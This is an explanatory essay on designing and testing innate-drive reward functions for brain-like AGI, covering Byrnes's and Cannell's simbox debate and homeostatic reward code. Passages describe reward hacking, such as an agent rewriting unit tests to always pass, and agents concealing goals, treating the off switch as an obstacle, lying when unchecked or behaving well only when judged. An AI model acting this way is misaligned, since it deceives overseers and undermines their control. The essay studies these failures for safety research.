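# Testing innate drive designs in small reinforcement learning experiments before building brain-like AGI

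## What innate drives are and why one would test them early

An innate drive is an unlearned source of reward or punishment, such as pain, hunger or curiosity. In an artificial agent, the counterpart is a component of the reward function, the fixed code that scores what happens to the agent. The agent learns from these scores. Some AI safety researchers expect future systems to learn much as the human brain does, starting with almost no knowledge and a small set of drives. They call an artificial general intelligence of this kind brain-like AGI, and they think the choice of drives will largely determine what goals it develops. Nobody has built one, but people can already write a candidate drive as code, put it into a small simulated agent, and observe what the agent ends up pursuing.

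Much of the vocabulary here comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who has published and revised an online series on brain-like AGI since 2022. Large language models dominate AI in 2026, but Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that they are far from being able to found a company and grow it for years without human intervention. People can do this, and he thinks their brains run a form of reinforcement learning. According to an essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk, Yann LeCun's proposed route to AGI is close to Byrnes's, but many AI researchers disagree because they think a large enough language model may need neither lifelong learning nor an explicit world model.

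### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward and punishment, without showing it the right answers. For example, a simulated mouse might be placed in a corridor of three squares, with food on the right-hand one. The mouse starts on the left and steps left or right each turn. Its reward function, a single line of code, gives 1 point for reaching the food, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that picks a step in each square, and it starts out random. Its value function is a running estimate of how much reward will follow from each square, and it starts at 0 for every square.

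Learning consists of correcting those estimates. The simplest correction rule is the one that *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* applies to monkeys working for large and small rewards:

V ← V + α(R − V)

V is the estimate, R is the reward that arrived, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what came and what the estimate had been. For a task with several steps, the value of the next square has to count as well:

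V(square) ← V(square) + α[R + γV(next square) − V(square)]

Here γ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Take α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first run the mouse wanders until it steps from the middle square onto the food. It gets 1 point where the estimate was 0, so the value of the middle square rises to 0.5. Suppose that on the second run it walks straight to the food. The left-hand square gives no reward itself, but its value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 because it leads to the middle square, whose value then rises to 0.75. After a third such run the two values are 0.45 and 0.875, and with more runs they approach 0.9 and 1.

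An actor-critic agent learns its policy (the actor) and its value function (the critic) as separate parts. The actor learns from the prediction errors, becoming more likely to repeat a step that turns out better than the critic estimated and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. On the second run, the mouse's move from left to middle produces a prediction error of 0.45 even though there is no food on that step, so the actor becomes more likely to step right. Between rare rewards, most of the actor's training comes from the critic in this way, so the critic's mistakes lead to mistakes in behaviour.

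A model-based agent also learns to predict what will happen next, and it can use those predictions to evaluate plans before acting. A mouse with a model of the corridor could compare "two steps right" with "stay here" without moving. The learned value function scores each imagined plan, because the reward function scores only what has happened. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, expects brain-like AGI to be a not-yet-invented variation on actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning.

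If we change one line of the mouse's code so that it earns a point for every turn it spends on the left-hand square and nothing for food, the same learning rule will produce a mouse that sits still. The same is true of larger, real systems, where one learning algorithm can become very good at chess or Go, depending on the reward and data it gets. Without a reward, the algorithm has no aim. Byrnes points out that if the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program, always returned zero, the program's outputs would stay random forever.

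### A brain in two parts

In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), the third post of his series, Byrnes assigns more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume to what he calls the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. He claims that this subsystem starts out with the equivalent of random settings and becomes useful to the animal only through learning within the animal's lifetime. In his view it has no learned content at birth, but the previous post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, allows for innate learning rules, an innate large-scale wiring plan, and learning rates that vary from region to region.

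The remaining tenth, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth, and Byrnes compares it to the dull, specific rules in a company's tax software. When food is short, for example, one rule produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility and growth. Some rules bypass learning. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that responds to an incoming bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run. Experience can also alter the Steering Subsystem (a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus raises aggression after repeated wins in fights), but Byrnes regards such changes as adjusting a few settings, which is very different from storing a large amount of information.

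The innate drives belong to the Steering Subsystem. On Byrnes's account, the cortex runs roughly similar learning algorithms in squirrels and humans, but the two animals end up with different aims because their Steering Subsystems reward different things, such as burying nuts in autumn or gaining social status. He admits that this is oversimplified.

An innate drive differs from an everyday goal such as getting out of debt, which a person can have only after years of learning what money is. No circuit in the brainstem responds to debt. The designer of an artificial drive has the same problem. A line of code can easily reward an agent for finding food on a square, but code written before the agent learns can't pick out the concepts behind "act ethically" or "cure Alzheimer's". In a system that learns from scratch, those concepts will be unlabelled somewhere inside an enormous learned data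 structure, if they are there at all.

Neuroscientists dispute this picture, and Byrnes is unsure how mainstream it is. He counts connectionist modellers such as Randall O'Reilly as likely supporters. He counts evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker as opponents, since they hold that the cortex comes with specialised innate modules. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argued that the genome encodes most animal behaviour, and that animals start life with highly structured wiring that lets them learn fast. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, asked how a comparatively simple genome could specify trillions of connections. Their examples of innate skill were spiders building webs soon after birth and monkeys fearing snakes.

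These examples are weaker evidence against Byrnes's theory than they might seem. Spiders have no cortex, and he can attribute the young monkey's fear to its brainstem. He objects that Zador's paper treats the brain as a single unit and never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ in how much innate knowledge they hold. The disagreement is about where innate knowledge is located, and only evidence from the newborn cortex would settle it. The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put the species-specific detail there. The essay also calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

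Researchers also disagree about the label "reinforcement learning". The best-known evidence for applying it to brains is that the activity of some dopamine neurons resembles a prediction error, the same quantity that trained the mouse in the corridor. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports general agreement that some sort of prediction error drives learning, but much controversy over how the brain computes it. It also reserves "reinforcement learning" for learning about the effects of one's own actions, excluding learned associations between outside events. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* challenges the label more directly. In mice, the rate of learning rose in proportion to the time between rewards, so the number of cue–reward pairings in a fixed period didn't affect how much the animals learned. Standard models predict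 that more pairings produce more learning, because each pairing adds to it. The study favours a model in which the animal learns by looking back from a reward to its possible causes. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that in one such model, dopamine signals a causal association rather than a prediction error.

Whether mice are reinforcement learners matters less for software experiments, because the experimenter chooses the learning rule and can make the agent one. The dispute becomes a problem when someone copies a drive from an animal and expects it to have the same effect in a machine that learns differently.

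### Drives that people have and drives that programmers might add

Byrnes sorts possible drives into three categories. Category A contains the drives a system needs to become intelligent at all, and curiosity is his leading candidate. Early in training, a system has not yet learned that seeking information is useful, so something has to reward exploration for its own sake. Once it knows a lot, it can seek information because doing so has helped before. He more tentatively adds a drive to pay attention to people, speech or technology, since a system with only curiosity might study the shapes of clouds forever.

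Category B contains the other innate drives that humans have, including hunger, disgust, awe, fear of spiders and, most importantly, the social instincts, which Byrnes thinks underlie compassion, guilt and the sense of fairness. Category C contains any other drive a programmer could think of. His examples include drives to raise a company's bank balance, to invent a better solar cell, and to do whatever the human supervisor wants, though nobody knows how to write the last of these.

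Byrnes's argument depends heavily on placing the social instincts in category B. His main evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths, whose social instincts seem very different from most people's, can still understand the world and carry out elaborate plans. Part of this evidence is weak because it comes from a couple of people he has known. But his argument only requires that intelligence without compassion be possible. If it is, developers in a hurry can copy the brain's learning algorithms, then add curiosity and whatever category C drive gets results. They can do this without working out how compassion is built, and Byrnes expects that by default nobody will until late.

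### Two ways a drive can go wrong

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. Suppose a reward function rewards a code-writing agent for passing unit tests, which are automatic checks on small pieces of code. The agent can replace the tests with a line that always reports success, and earn full reward even if the code does not work. The fault here is in the reward function, which rewards reported success instead of working code.

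Goal misgeneralization means learning a goal that fits the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. Byrnes gives the example of the many people who have never tried a highly addictive drug and avoid it because they do not want to become addicted. Taking the drug would trigger a large innate reward, but they plan using their value function, which was formed by other experience and rates taking the drug as bad. Because they never take it, the reward never changes that estimate. Some people go further and in effect edit their own reward function, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram. These choices are admirable in people, but a programmer who wrote an agent's reward function and relied on it to predict the agent's behavior would not expect similar choices.

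The remedies for these two failures conflict. More training makes the value function match the reward function more closely, including any loophole in it. Stopping training early may keep the agent from learning the loophole, but then its aims depend on whatever it happened to experience before then.

### Why test now, and the plain doubt about it

Nobody knows which reward function, if any, would yield an AGI that cares about people. In December 2025 Byrnes called for a field of reward function design, arguing that reinforcement learning researchers have worked far more on how to maximise rewards than on what the rewards should be. The few existing ideas include curiosity, reward shaping (extra rewards that guide an agent towards a distant goal) and inverse reinforcement learning (working out a reward function from somebody's behaviour), and he would like to see dozens more. He thinks human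 social instincts show that a suitable reward function can exist, although nobody can yet write it down. A reward function is a short piece of code and a small agent takes little compute to train, so researchers can quickly run a first test of a new idea.

Another reason to test drives early is that people may have only a limited time to learn about them by trial and error. Developers now deal with badly behaved agents through what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train the agent, watch it, and if it does the wrong thing, turn it off, change the reward function or the environment, and try again. He expects this to work for some time and then fail irreversibly, once an agent plans well enough to treat the off switch as an obstacle and conceal its goals.

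Results from today's small agents may not carry over to brain-like AGI. Byrnes thinks his own bank-balance drive would work for a while, but would fail once the agent became competent enough to borrow the money or hack into the bank's website. The drive would pass any test on an agent too limited to think of borrowing. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning in the world long after its designers had lost control of its surroundings, and Byrnes suspects that its upbringing would then matter little compared with its reward function and environment. Most small experiments stop well before this could happen.

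A good result in a small agent therefore deserves much less weight than a bad one. If a drive meant to produce helpfulness leads to cheating on a ten-by-ten grid, and the agent was able to learn the task, the designer has found a real fault after only an afternoon of computing. A more capable agent would probably find the same loophole.

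## Deciding what a drive test is meant to show

An experimenter who says a drive works could mean that its code fires at the right moments, or that an AGI trained on it would care about people. An afternoon's experiment can be good evidence for the first claim but almost none for the second, so it helps to write down the claim, and a result that would count against it, before training anything. Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, a startup founder who has blogged about neuroscience and AI safety, have argued about how much such tests can establish. Cannell hopes that tests in simulated worlds can get developers most of the way to a safe AGI, and Byrnes is much less optimistic.

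### Raising an AGI in a closed world

Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposes raising brain-like agents in "simboxes" (simulation sandboxes), closed virtual worlds where the agents are born, grow up and die. Engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and Cannell thinks powerful AGI is probably far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

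Cannell's agents start out selfish, driven first towards empowerment, which roughly means having many options in the future. (One formal version maximises the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observations, so that its actions strongly affect what it observes.) He thinks an AGI probably can't learn enough without some drive of this kind, but he also calls it obviously dangerous. An agent growing up among others has to predict them, so it will learn models of what they want. The design then has to connect those models to the agent's own motivation, so that by adulthood it works for the values or the empowerment of others. The agent may not have learned enough about anyone else if the switch comes too early, and it may become powerful while still selfish if the switch comes too late.

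Testing shows whether a design makes this switch. A simbox run places an agent design in a world with a mix of other agents and measures its intelligence and altruism. To measure altruism, the world's designers steer the agent into situations where others would care strongly about its choice. Panels of human judges score the choices, and narrow AI systems trained on their ratings can do some of the scoring. The judges may also inspect the agent's memories and inner monologue. The agent never learns its scores, so it can't learn to please the judges.

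Cannell wants a final exam for the most promising designs, in which one agent acquires supreme magical powers and must either give up its own life to resurrect and empower everyone else, or rule forever at their expense. The developers could then copy the other agents, living or dead, out of several such worlds and ask them which winner's world they would prefer to be resurrected in. *Blog post review*, a November 2022 post on the Bayesian Investor blog, interpreted the test as whether an agent helps others or conquers the world. Cannell replied that a fully altruistic agent might conquer the world to stop a worse one from doing so, and that the test is what it does afterwards.

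Most simboxes would be less grand. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, and something like Minecraft would come next. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes an existing setup similar to the text version, in which four copies of one language model try to survive for 13 turns and can talk, move around and give each other energy. Cannell also credits a 2021 paper by Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques with showing that agents in simple environments can learn to empower others. But those agents had no complex learned world model, so the work did not require finding "another agent" inside one.

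Cannell expects an agent's altruism score to fluctuate as it grows up, so he wants many evaluations. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) gives another reason to keep testing. In its experiment, a language model made the decisions for 100 simulated barley and hops farms over 100 rounds. Unconditional altruism eroded quickly. Trading only with partners who promised to return output to humans slowed the decline, but alignment ended up about as low. Both arrangements would have looked much better in a test that covered only the first few rounds.

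### What the agents must not know

Cannell's agents would lack the concepts of computation and simulation. Their worlds would be low-tech, with magic in place of technology, including magical counterparts to nuclear weapons and mind uploading (running a copy of a person's mind on a computer). He argues that intelligence is not much use for escaping the simulation without the right knowledge, just as a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might at best become a philosopher like Plato, and would more likely become a farmer.

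This ignorance is meant to keep the agents contained, but the test also depends on it, because an agent that thinks it is being judged has a reason to behave well whatever its values are. Cannell worries about this more than about escape, and he wants the world's designers to avoid religions that promise an afterlife as a reward for altruism. He takes some comfort from Confucianism and Greek philosophy, which suggest that a culture can do without such beliefs.

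*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models this problem more precisely. A simulator tests an agent several times and deploys it only if it behaves. Repeated tests screen out agents that sometimes misbehave. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of misbehaving in each test has only about a 1 per cent chance of passing twenty in a row. But repeated tests also give an agent that would rather misbehave a reason to act well most of the time, if not always. An agent with a clean record may therefore have good values, or bad values and a reason to hide them. Cannell's ignorant agents would have no reason to hide bad values.

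Today's language models do not meet his condition. Most of the models examined in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) considered, in a majority of samples, whether the internet services they were using were simulated. A drive-trained agent that learns from scratch is a better candidate, since its designers control everything it can learn.

### Checking a theory or tinkering

Byrnes replied that simbox testing is an excellent idea, and that people should start now on building secure sandbox software and the habit of using it. But he would treat the tests mainly as an extra layer of protection, on top of other reasons to expect a safe AGI. He distinguished developers who use the tests to check a strong theory of why their design should produce good values from developers who have no such theory and keep adjusting the design until the agents behave well.

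Real projects fall somewhere between the two. Byrnes puts Vanessa Kosoy's search for a mathematical proof of safety at the theoretical end, and training on human feedback across many tasks near the other. He puts Alex Turner's plan in the middle. Turner would try to guess what a young agent will be thinking in each situation and time the rewards to encourage the right motivations. Byrnes himself hopes only to land somewhere in the middle, as close to the theoretical end as he can.

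He objects to tinkering because training code that produced a safe agent in the test world might produce a dangerous one in the real world. The developers would not release the agent that passed, since it grew up in a world of magic and knows nothing about ours. They would run the same code again with access to the real world, and the new agent would learn different concepts from different experiences.

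Suppose that a design makes the agent want to empower whatever its world model classifies as another agent. In a fantasy village, everything that moves and talks on its own may well be a real agent. The real world also has animatronic robots. Byrnes says that even a simple one gives him a visceral impression of agency, and that an AGI working to empower such robots would be doing the wrong thing. In a harder case from the Bayesian Investor review, an AGI might pass every easy test of telling humans from non-humans and still be wrong about whether an uploaded mind is the person it came from. Both cases stem from the difficulty of finding unlabelled concepts in a learned world model, which Byrnes calls ontology identification in a comment on *We need a field of reward function design* and lists among the obstacles to one family of alignment plans.

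The agents' ignorance of computation makes the simbox safe, but it is also one of the main ways the simbox differs from reality. Adding computers and robots would reduce that difference, but an agent that understands computation could start to wonder whether it is running on a computer, which would put both the containment and the test at risk. Byrnes considers giving agents the concept of computation a dangerous step that is hard to reason about and risky to try out in a simbox.

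A theory makes the difference between the two worlds easier to manage, because designers can use it to predict where the design should fail. If the theory is that the agent recognises others by how they move, for example, they can fill a simulated village with magical puppets and see whether the agent starts looking after them. The village doesn't need to contain computers for this test. Someone tinkering without a theory would have no particular reason to try puppets. But Byrnes does not believe that anyone yet has a theory good enough to make all the remaining ways of failing testable in a simbox.

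### Cannell's answers

Cannell thinks Byrnes exaggerates the shift. He says that people born in the year 0 and in 2000 grew up with very different concepts, and that this seems to have made little difference to human alignment. In his view, any useful mechanism for aligning an AGI should be at least as robust as a human brain under such a mild change. If necessary, the simbox could include analogues of technological ideas. He also wants to test designs among many kinds of agents with many kinds of values, so that the design that passes serves whoever is around.

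The comparison between centuries is good evidence that some set of innate drives can keep working as people learn new concepts. Parents loved their children before anybody had heard of a computer, and they still do. But many Romans saw nothing wrong with slavery, which suggests that the same drives can lead to quite different views about who deserves care. The comparison is also limited to drives that evolution had already built and that worked among other humans. Cannell's statement that an alignment mechanism *should* be as robust as a brain is a requirement. Developers still need to find out whether a particular candidate meets it, and they can't test that directly in a simbox without computers. Testing among agents with varied values helps with unfamiliar wishes, but it helps less with robots and uploads, where the question is whether anyone is there to have wishes.

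Cannell says that a theory would be ideal but that one mostly has to settle for trial and error. Deep learning has more theory than it used to, but he thinks tinkering drove most of its progress. That history is hard to dispute. But researchers who tinkered with image classifiers could test them on the kind of pictures they cared about, and a misclassified picture did no lasting harm. Developers can't do the same with an AGI whose first real test comes after its release, and its mistakes could do lasting harm.

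Repeated trials also create a problem of selection. The agents never see their scores, but the scores decide which designs survive. Suppose that developers try 200 designs, of which two are sound, and that an unsound design has a 5 per cent chance of passing. About ten unsound designs will pass along with the two sound ones. More tests will weed out those that were merely lucky. They won't weed out a design that passes because every simbox lacks computers, however many simboxes the developers build. (Committing in advance to the tests that will count, as some automated searches for drives do, helps with luck for the same reason and leaves the other problem alone.)

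*Blog post review* suggests that a small village could reveal many types of psychopathy, but not how an AGI treats outgroups. It also suggests that a world with few resources might make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. A commenter there objected that the other inhabitants would have to be intelligent and humanlike for the test to be useful, and that nobody knows how to make such beings without uploading people. Trial and error also multiplies the computation needed. Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, provided that they share most of their memories and skills. The reviewer expects this sharing to hinder testing a diverse set of instincts.

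Byrnes has the stronger argument about what a pass would mean, but he has shown only that the shift in concepts could make a safe design dangerous, not how likely this is. Nobody has the theory he would like to test, and tinkering may be how people find it. He thinks Cannell undersells his own plan, which contains fairly specific ideas about how altruism should develop and how it might fail. To that extent, Byrnes and Cannell recommend the same experiments.

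Small experiments also have an advantage over simboxes here, because the experimenter doesn't need to keep the agent ignorant for safety. The experimenter can train an agent without some concept, introduce it later and see what happens to the agent's behaviour. An agent on a ten-by-ten grid will never acquire the concept of computation, but the experimenter can introduce something simpler, such as a puppet.

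### A ladder of claims

Claims about a drive range from modest to very ambitious, and it helps to order them by strength, because stronger claims need more evidence. For example, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes compares a negative reward for lying with a negative reward for getting caught lying. In practice the two are the same, because the reward function can respond only to lies that are detected, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one.

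A toy version has two boxes, one of which contains food. The agent can see which one, and it signals one of the boxes to a partner. The partner walks to that box and may open it, while the agent gets whatever is in the other. A false signal earns the agent 1 point of food, and a true one earns it nothing. The drive subtracts 2 points whenever the partner opens the box and finds it empty. The designer wants the agent to signal truthfully, whether or not the partner checks.

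| Claim | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The drive can be coded | In a set of scripted scenes, the penalty follows every false signal that the partner discovers, and nothing else | The penalty also follows a true signal, because a third animal ate the food before the partner arrived |
| It produces the wanted behaviour | When the partner always opens the box, agents with the drive signal truthfully on at least 95 per cent of turns, and agents without it mostly lie | Agents with the drive lie about as often as the others, or stop signalling altogether |
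| The learned values hold in new environments | The trained agents stay as truthful in unfamiliar rooms, including rooms where a lock keeps the partner out of the box | False signals become common where the box is locked |
| They hold for other learning algorithms | Agents that plan with a world model are as truthful as simple actor-critic agents | The planners learn to block the partner's path, and then lie |
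| They would hold in an AGI | An AGI trained on the drive tells the truth even when it is certain that nobody can check | The AGI deceives people when it can't be caught; short of that, undetected lies become more common as test agents get better at predicting their partners |

The 95 per cent figure is arbitrary, but experimenters should choose it before seeing the results. The agent must also be capable of learning the task, because an agent that signals at random provides no evidence about the drive.

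This drive should pass the second test and will probably fail the third. If the partner opens the box with probability *q*, a lie earns 1 − 2*q* points on average and the truth earns 0. An agent that lies loses a point if the partner always checks, but gains half a point on average if the partner checks one time in four. Lying scores better than telling the truth whenever *q* is below one half, and any agent that can tell when its partner is likely to check will learn this with enough practice.

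An agent that has never met a locked box might still tell the truth in front of one. The experimenter could easily take this for honesty, but the agent may just not have learned that some lies go unpunished. If the experimenter adds locked boxes to the training rooms, the agent will learn from the reward function to lie there. The good result therefore depends on the agent not knowing something it would learn outside, which is a small version of the simbox problem.

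Testing the fourth claim requires several learning algorithms that differ in ways likely to matter, such as whether the agent plans. Five versions of the same actor-critic program would add little. No experiment on small agents can confirm the fifth claim. A trend across agents of increasing ability could count heavily against it, but the absence of such a trend would be only weak support, for reasons discussed with the evidence on scale. Watching the AGI itself would not settle the matter either. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes counts an AGI as scheming if it pretends to be docile while looking for a chance to escape control, even if the chance never comes and it cooperates to the end. To believe the fifth claim, one would need a theory of why this drive makes an agent value honesty when nobody is checking, and there is no obvious reason why a penalty for getting caught would do that.

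## Writing a drive as a reward function

A drive usually starts out as a phrase such as "get food when hungry". To turn it into a reward function, a programmer has to settle what counts as getting food, how hungry the agent is at the moment, how many points a meal earns, and how those points compare with the agent's other rewards. The code therefore needs a detector, a number that stores the internal need, a rule for paying reward, and a weight. For a simulated animal that eats by stepping onto a food square, five lines are enough:

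```
ate        = food_on(square)                        # detector
new_hunger = 0 if ate else min(1, hunger + 1/160)   # internal need
relief     = hunger**2 - new_hunger**2              # payment rule
reward     = task_reward + weight * relief          # weight
hunger     = new_hunger
```

These lines simplify a design from Metoyer (2026). *Satisfied, Not Solving* tested it on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world tasks. In the DoorKey task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Metoyer gave it three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows a little at each step. Each view that is new to the agent in that episode lowers the need to see new views by 0.1. Picking something up or opening a door lowers the matching need to 0.

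Even in a world this simple, the detectors don't quite match the verbal descriptions of the drives. Metoyer reports that the door detector in DoorKey responds to any change in whether a door is open or locked, so an agent can relieve its need to open doors by closing one. Metoyer also reports that the training program attached the detector before the simulator had generated its first map, so no door event counted during the first episode. A programmer could find faults like these in minutes with a few tests in which a scripted agent opens a door, closes it, drops the key and picks it up again.

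The weight is harder to check because it means little without the rest of the code. Metoyer wanted to compare the exploring need with an ordinary novelty bonus, and chose the weight so that an agent acting at random would earn the same reward from either. The weight was 1.226 when the need grew by 1/640 a step, and 7.355 when it grew by 1/160 a step. Growth four times as fast therefore required about six times the weight.

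### One need, worked by hand

The payment rule goes back to the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, who in 2011 modelled animals as reducing the gap between their internal state and a stable set point. They called this gap the drive, and they defined reward as a reduction in it. Their general formula, which *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) restates, has adjustable exponents. Metoyer uses squares and puts the set point at zero need:

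D(h) = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

reward = D(h before the step) − D(h after the step)

Take an agent with one need, which grows by 1/160 at every step without food:

| What happens | Need afterwards | Drive D afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode starts | 0.5 | 0.25 | none |
| The agent eats | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| It goes 40 steps without food | 0.25 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 in all |
| It eats again | 0 | 0 | +0.0625 |

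Getting hungry and eating again has earned the agent nothing. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 1 per cent, the cycle loses about 0.0065 points, because the penalty for growing hungry comes before the reward for eating. The agent therefore can't raise its total by starving itself to make food more rewarding. Gains and losses cancel in the same way over any sequence of steps, so without discounting the agent's total reward is its starting drive minus its final drive. That total can't exceed the starting drive, though agents have still found ways to exploit the reward. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent seeking this kind of reward also seeks a stable internal state, and that discounting favours the shortest route back to the set point.

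Squaring makes urgent needs count for more. If hunger is 0.8 and thirst is 0.2, lowering hunger by 0.1 earns 0.15 points, while lowering thirst by 0.1 earns only 0.03. The agent's priorities shift as its needs change, without anybody adjusting the weights. Roland Pihlakas, an independent AI safety researcher, objects more generally to adding up rewards with fixed weights when one reward has no upper limit, since enough gold could then make up for starvation. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) suggests penalties whose weight grows exponentially as a need moves away from its safe range.

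The formula doesn't specify whether an agent can have too much of something. In Metoyer's model, needs can't fall below zero, so eating when full brings no reward or penalty and only uses up time. Pihlakas penalises both hunger and overeating. If a model measures distance from the set point in both directions, an overfed agent has a reason to return to the point where hunger begins, which one would not expect of a sated animal. A programmer can avoid this by leaving a band around the set point where no penalty applies.

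Two other choices that look minor in the code change what the drive means. In the original framework, the internal state stays fixed while the agent is inactive, a limitation that *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) sets out to remove. The growth term in the five lines above serves a similar purpose by raising hunger whether or not the animal moves. But hunger in that code only lowers the reward, so an animal with a hunger of 1 walks as fast as any other. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) argues for giving agents a vulnerable body, in which a neglected need makes it harder for the agent to look after itself. To add that, the programmer has to change the simulated body as well as the reward function.

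### Bonuses for events and for novelty

A fixed bonus of 0.25 points per event is simpler to write than a need because it requires no hunger variable, but an agent could exploit it by repeating the event. In DoorKey, where an episode lasts up to 640 steps, an agent with this bonus for picking things up could drop the key and pick it up again about 320 times. This would earn it 80 points, while finishing the task earns at most 1. Under the homeostatic rule, the need grows by only 1/160 before the agent picks the key up again, so the second pick-up earns less than a ten-thousandth of a point, the same amount the agent lost as the need grew.

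A programmer can also stop the repetition by rewarding each event only once per episode, as Metoyer did in some comparison runs. This works for a key that the agent needs only once, but not for food, because the agent would have no reason to eat again after its first meal.

Curiosity bonuses fade with repetition and don't come back. Metoyer's comparison version gives the agent 1/√N the Nth time it sees the same view in an episode, multiplied by 0.001. Before that multiplication, the first sight of a wall is worth 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. An agent that stared at one wall for all 640 steps would collect about 0.05 points, and one that found a new view at every step would collect 0.64. The bonus has no set point, so the agent can never have enough novelty. Other curiosity bonuses reward the agent more when its model fails to predict what it sees. Their known weakness is that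 they keep rewarding it for watching anything random, such as television static, which it can never learn to predict.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reserves the word "intrinsic" for rewards that a program can compute from the agent's own observations, without using hidden properties of the environment. The hunger code above doesn't quite meet that standard, because its detector looks up food on the simulator's map instead of using the animal's eyes. The difference hardly matters for food under the animal's feet, but it matters a great deal for social drives.

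### When the drive is about a friend

Suppose the drive is to "feel bad when a friend is suffering". In a simulator, the programmer can read the friend's hunger from the computer's memory and subtract it from the agent's reward. Brains evolved without access to such a variable, and a robot's designers won't have one either. The drive has to work from sights and sounds, plus whatever the agent has learned about friends. In his post *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, last revised in 2025, Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. An innate circuit has to react to the learned pattern for "my friend is upset", even though the pattern's location in the world model can't be known in advance.

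Innate detectors on their own are too crude for this. Byrnes says that the apparent face detector in the human brainstem responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. The detector that makes mice run from birds responds to a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field. The brainstem region responsible is small and has low visual resolution, and about 25,000 genes have to specify the whole body, so there is little room for anything more precise. Byrnes and Cannell have argued about how many innate drives people have, but they roughly agree that a full description of the human reward function might take thousands of lines of pseudocode, which is a lot for a person to work out but very little compared with what a brain learns.

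Cannell proposes a solution called "correlation-guided proxy matching". In this scheme, an old part of the brain has a simple detector for some concept, and a newer part learns a much better version of it. Because the two tend to be active at the same time, the brain can use the crude detector to find the learned concept and connect it to the innate reaction. Cannell's example is sexual attraction, which he thinks could start from simple detectors for humanoid shapes and symmetry. Byrnes disputes some details but thinks the idea is on the right track.

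His own sketch of how goslings learn to follow their mother shows how a programmer could implement this. A learned predictor receives what the gosling sees and outputs a score for "mother". From roughly 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a crude innate detector responds to anything vaguely motherlike, and each time it does, it trains the predictor to give the current view a high score. The training then stops permanently, and the reward function can reward the gosling for being near whatever scores highly. The predictor may have learned to recognise one particular goose in detail, but its output is still at a fixed place in the program where the innate code can use it. Goslings can also imprint on boots and boxes, as one would expect if the innate detector is not very selective.

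An AI programmer doesn't have to fit the detector into a genome, so they could install an image classifier that never mistakes a boot for a goose. This would reduce false alarms, but the detector still couldn't respond to a friend suffering in the next room, because it only processes what the agent currently sees.

### Rewards for things out of sight

Byrnes uses a spider to explain the missing piece. A large spider is bad for an animal whether the animal sees it or has good reason to think it is behind the sofa. The genome can build a detector for the visible spider but not for the hidden one. The two situations involve many of the same concepts, so an animal that has learned to fear visible spiders will at first also be uneasy about hidden ones.

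Under the learning rule from the mouse's corridor, this unease would not last. Say seeing a spider gives a reward of −1, and the value of sitting near a hidden spider starts at −0.6 because of the resemblance. Each time the animal sits there without seeing the spider, the reward is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value goes from −0.6 to −0.3, then −0.15, then −0.075. The animal learns that hidden spiders are fine, and it may also learn to deal with visible ones by closing its eyes.

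Byrnes's remedy, which he calls "generalization upstream of the reward signals", is to place a learned predictor before the reward function, as in the gosling example. A predictor that has learned from visible spiders might give a score of 0.6 when the animal thinks one is behind the sofa. The reward function turns this score into an actual reward of −0.6. The prediction error is then zero, so the value stays at −0.6 however often the animal sits there.

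This works only if the predictor's own score doesn't fade. If the crude detector kept correcting the predictor at every step, the predictor would also learn that spiders behind sofas produce no detections, and the fear would fade one stage earlier. The gosling's predictor avoids this because its training ends. In another of Byrnes's sketches, about small children who fear strangers, the innate circuit keeps training the predictors but sometimes relies on their output. If they predict safety and comfort, the circuit treats the adult as safe. Anyone who writes a drive of this kind has to decide when the detector should correct the predictor and when the reward function should use the predictor's output.

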